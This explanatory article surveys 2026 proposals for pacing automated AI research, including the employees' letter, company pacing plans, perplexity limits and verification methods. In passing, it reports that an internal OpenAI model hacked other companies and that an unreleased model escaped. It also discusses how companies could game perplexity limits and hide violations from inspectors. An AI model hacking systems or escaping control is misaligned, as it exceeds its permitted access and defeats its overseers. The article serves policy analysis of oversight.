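Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, made an early argument for preparation in February 2026. In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, he wrote that companies would soon automate much of their research and that the effect on AI progress was very uncertain. He started with Amodei's estimate that individual companies improve efficiency by about 400% a year. If automated researchers found improvements in proportion to their numbers, ten times as many researchers would raise the rate to 4,000%. Ball thought this unlikely and suggested that the rate might double to 800%, or rise only to 480%.

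He also doubted that outsiders would notice the difference. To a bystander, a car passing at 200 miles an hour and one passing at 300 both just look very fast. If he is right, a government that waits for an obvious sign of acceleration might miss it, particularly because most of the work happens out of public view.

Ball nonetheless wanted policymakers to "keep the hysterics to a minimum". He argued for targeted action whatever effect automation turned out to have, starting with a measure to reveal more about it. His follow-up in Hyperdimensional a week later, *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, opens with OpenAI's announcement that early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex had helped to develop the final model.

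Fist and colleagues come to a similar conclusion with a much longer list of measures. They start from three claims that they think underlie the employees' letter of July 2026, discussed below. They think the first, that companies are close to fully automating AI research, has some empirical support. The other two, that this would be dangerous and that pacing is a good response, rest more on qualitative arguments, but they could not rule them out. They also found only limited evidence that AI was already speeding up progress. That was a fair summary in August. Three months later, METR's assessment of Anthropic strengthened the evidence for acceleration but did little to settle how dangerous acceleration is.

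They also try to define "pacing" more precisely. In their version, the government would first specify which kinds of automated research could cause severe harm, and set thresholds. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move staff and chips to other work, such as helping people use existing AI or doing research that makes further automation safer. Progress could still be much faster than it is today.

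People who disagree about the future of AI can still agree now on an if-then rule like this. Someone who expects AI research to hit a bottleneck should see almost no burden in the rule, since they would expect no company to cross the threshold. But Fist and colleagues leave the thresholds to be set later and give only illustrations, such as an AI system that finds an efficient way to break a widely used form of encryption. If a system can already do that, it may be too late to respond by moving staff to safety research.

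They judge possible measures by five criteria. A good measure should:

- target only AI development that could cause serious and irreversible harm
- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible
- cost little or bring clear benefits even if automated research never becomes dangerous
- avoid putting more cautious companies and countries at a systematic disadvantage
- avoid creating a regulatory system that people are likely to misuse, for example to concentrate power in a few companies

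Their 23 measures fall into seven groups.

| Purpose | Measures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 2 | Companies publish data on automation, and Congress protects whistleblowers |
| Government expertise | 3 | At least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that evaluates AI models |
| Risk management | 1 | Guidelines on thresholds and on what should happen when a company crosses one |
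| Verification | 6 | Prizes, shared test hardware and a pilot data centre |
| Resilience | 2 | Faster repair of software flaws and screening of DNA orders |
| A longer American lead | 7 | Tighter export controls on chips and more electricity for data centres |
| International cooperation | 2 | Joint guidelines with China |

Most of these measures, such as better software security, would be useful whether or not AI research speeds up, and a prize for verification technology costs little if nobody wins it. The measures to extend the American lead are harder to classify as preparation. More electricity and data centres would also give companies more compute for automated research, and tighter export controls could make China less willing to cooperate. Fist and colleagues reply that a longer lead would give the United States time to be careful and more leverage in negotiations.

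They want companies to share figures on automation voluntarily, and would limit legal transparency duties to matters such as risk management, incidents and whistleblowers. Figures shared voluntarily could be as hard to compare as those that Anthropic and OpenAI published in September.

Some bills in Congress would help. Under the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, companies would periodically send the Department of Commerce confidential summaries of the risks from their internal models and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, would require reports on an internal model that had shown, unprompted, that it could materially speed up AI research. That requirement addresses recursive self-improvement much more directly than anything in the existing state laws. According to Fist and colleagues, neither California's law nor New York's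 would have required OpenAI to disclose that one of its internal models had hacked other companies.

### The employees' letter

That hack, which OpenAI disclosed on July 21, made slowing AI development a mainstream proposal. A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the signatories included senior executives. The number of signatories later passed 1,300.

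The signatories warn that capabilities could advance faster than people can understand or control them, and that society may need "the option to buy time". The letter, most of which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, makes one request, that the American government support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the signatories don't ask for a stop or a pause. The letter therefore belongs in the "prepare" column of the table, although many people read it as a call to slow down.

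The letter's modesty helps explain why so many people at competing companies signed it and why OpenAI endorsed it as a company. The letter is therefore weak evidence that AI workers want a slowdown now. It is better evidence that many of them think one may become necessary and that nobody yet knows how to carry one out.

The signatories say companies don't slow down because each is under intense pressure not to do so alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses the game theory term for a situation in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each does better by defecting whatever the others do. Two companies might both prefer a careful pace to a race. But if one slows down, the other can win its customers, and if one races, the other has to race too.

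Companies can slow down alone for a while. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety after the unreleased model escaped. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, later wrote that the company had also paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September, "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI" (The Rupture Brief, 2026, *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point*). That same month Altman told staff that he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rivals (Siddiqui, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, 2026). OpenAI had just launched GPT-6 Astra, so a company can pause training and still release new products.

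### Anthropic's proposals

In June, Anthropic suggested a "global coordination mechanism" to slow or even pause AI development. According to Scientific American, this would require all the leading companies to take part and a credible way to show that they had slowed down. Anthropic mentioned treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model but gave few specifics. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told the magazine, "I don't think it's a genuine call to slow down".

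An offer with conditions that nobody can yet meet does cost a company very little. Amodei's essay in September was more concrete. He proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check both finished models and the way the company trains them.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this coordination is legally difficult, so it would need government support.
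3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step and has since begun working with such evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that bank regulators sometimes place inside banks.

Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because people had no good use for the extra time. Models then could not deceive or act on their own well enough for researchers to learn much about those dangers by studying them. He now considers current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how AI goes wrong, and believes an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk. A slowdown would only postpone the danger if companies used the time to build products instead of doing this research.

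In November, Amodei outlined a law based on five principles. Under the first three, companies would have to assess risks, undergo tests and audits, and let outside evaluators work among their staff. The other two would limit the pace of development, one of them specifically to keep companies from reaching full recursive self-improvement. American states could add stricter rules, and companies that followed the law could still be sued, according to passages quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

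Amodei still rejects a halt. He considers it infeasible, fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, and thinks companies can build it safely. People who think developers are not on track to solve the alignment problem before superintelligence tend to favour a halt for that reason. Mowshowitz objects to Amodei's wider strategy, in which Anthropic stays at the frontier so that rivals copy its safety practices. He argues that if those practices are still inadequate, the company is encouraging others to race towards superintelligence without making the race safe.

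### Limits based on perplexity

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 30), company leaders Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how capable AI becomes, rather than on how fast it improves. Companies would agree how far AI may exceed human ability and would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before going further. The limits could loosen as safety techniques improve. Altman and Brockman want limits even for AI that does what its makers intend, because "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

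Such a limit needs a measure. Eight days earlier, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) had suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 2 is as uncertain about the next fragment of a text as if it were choosing between two equally likely options.

OpenAI measures its models' loss, the logarithm of perplexity, on some of its own code that it keeps out of training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began to solve open mathematical problems once it reached about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity, the equivalent number of equally likely options, fell from about 2.7 to about 2.1. That looks like a small change for such a large difference in ability, so the exact position of a limit would matter a great deal.

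Perplexity has an advantage over computing power as the basis for a limit, because it also falls when a company finds a more efficient way to train. A METR researcher quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) thought perplexity much better than compute alone for this reason.

The measurements also show how quickly a company might reach a limit. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. At the old rate, a company would take more than two years to reach a limit set 0.05 below its current loss, compared with about four months at the new rate. The figures don't show how much of the acceleration came from AI's help with research rather than from other causes, such as larger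 training runs.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and welcomed shared measures, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Perplexity measures a model only as it is after the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher on Anthropic's capability index.

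If companies agreed to limit only the first stage of training, Kaplan expects them to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. Each company also measures the loss on its own code, so the numbers are not comparable. A company close to a limit would want its loss to look high, and could raise it by choosing code that is unusually hard to predict, or by leaving some kinds of text out of the first stage and teaching them to the model later.

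Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much progress would escape such a limit, using models whose weights anyone can download. Among those with the same perplexity, scores on Epoch AI's index still rose 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier (confidence interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov is unsure whether this result applies to the leading companies. If it does, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress, and companies might recover some of the lost speed by working harder on the other stages of training.

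Perplexity also doesn't measure how a company uses a model. Ten thousand agents could speed up AI research considerably even if they ran on a model that stayed below the limit. A workable agreement would probably need several metrics, including some that track how far a company has automated its research, and outsiders to check them. Kaplan proposes embedded evaluators, while Altman and Brockman name no outside verifier in their proposal. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicts that OpenAI will find it hard to pace AI at all, let alone get every frontier developer to agree on a method.

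### Would less careful developers catch up?

Fist and colleagues estimate that the United States leads China in AI by about eight months. If American companies ran at half speed for a year and Chinese companies kept their pace, the lead would shrink to about two months. If the slowdown continued, companies that had not agreed to any limits would take the lead.

The loss would probably be smaller, because Chinese companies train their models partly on the outputs of American ones and would have less to copy. The United States also has about ten times as much AI computing power as China. Fist and colleagues think stricter controls on chips and action against copying could extend the lead to more than two years in the best case, which would leave much more time for caution. Amodei supports three bills to introduce such measures. But they take time to work, and a stolen model could quickly erase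 the lead. The objection is therefore strong against a long slowdown by one country but much weaker against a short one, such as a delay of some weeks before a company uses a new model for research.

A slowdown would also delay benefits. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, accepts this. Fist and colleagues reply that most of the benefits of existing models have yet to reach people, so chips taken away from automated research could do good elsewhere. This answers only part of the objection, because wider use of today's models can't replace a discovery that only a stronger model could make.

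The rules might also protect the companies that help to write them. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but doubts that the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed slowing development.

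Whether rules entrench the leading companies depends on how the rules are designed. A limit on the most capable models holds back whoever is ahead and lets others catch up. Expensive audits or licences for every developer would favour large companies, and a private agreement among the leading companies could become a cartel. These risks are a good reason for governments to set the limits themselves and apply them only to the most capable models.

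In September, the lawmakers who led the drafting of three state AI safety laws nevertheless urged the companies to act together without waiting for a national law. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they said coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

### What verification would have to check

Within one country, a government could enforce limits today through inspections and the threat of legal action. Between rivals, each side would have to check where the other keeps its chips and what they are doing. Fist and colleagues describe several methods, none of them mature:

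- **Meters** record the electricity a data centre uses. Large training runs produce coordinated peaks in power use, while running a finished model for customers tends to use less power and use it more evenly.
- **Security features in chips** confirm what software a chip has run without revealing the company's secrets.
- **Spot checks** repeat a small random sample of a data centre's work to see whether the results match what the company declared.
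- **AI inspectors** read confidential records, answer only whether the company broke the agreement, and then erase what they have read.

Spot checks can work well against large violations. If inspectors repeat 1% of all computing jobs and a forbidden project takes 300 jobs, they have a 95% chance of catching at least one. If the project takes ten jobs, the chance is only about 10%.

Automated AI research is harder to detect than a large training run. An agent that designs experiments runs on a model that has already been trained, and its power use may look just like that of an agent answering customers. Inspectors would have to know what the agent was working on. Fist and colleagues consider a rule that allows reinforcement learning only for safety, and concede that compliance may be impossible to verify even in principle.

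A country could also hide whole data centres. Today's largest training runs need so much electricity that satellites and records of chip sales would probably reveal them. By 2030, according to a forecast that Fist and colleagues cite, a single run could need at least four gigawatts. But they also think training may be getting ten times more efficient every year. At that rate, a four-gigawatt run would need only 40 megawatts two years later, which is much easier to conceal. Limits on what AI systems may be trained to do would become harder to enforce every year. Inspectors would also need to look in other countries. The White House says that a Chinese company trained its best model on American chips in Thailand.

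Talks between the United States and China are nowhere near this level of detail. After a state visit in September 2026, the White House announced steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents. In November, Donald Trump said he and Xi Jinping had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front*. Neither government has announced a limit on automated AI research or a way to verify one.

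Fist and colleagues suggest that the United States and China start with joint guidelines on the risks of automated research and discussions about which verification technologies each would accept. American and Chinese companies set a modest precedent in 2024, when they signed a set of voluntary safety commitments in Seoul. The United States and the Soviet Union verified limits on nuclear weapons without trusting each other, but they had equipment that worked, while engineers still have to build most of the equipment needed to verify limits on AI.
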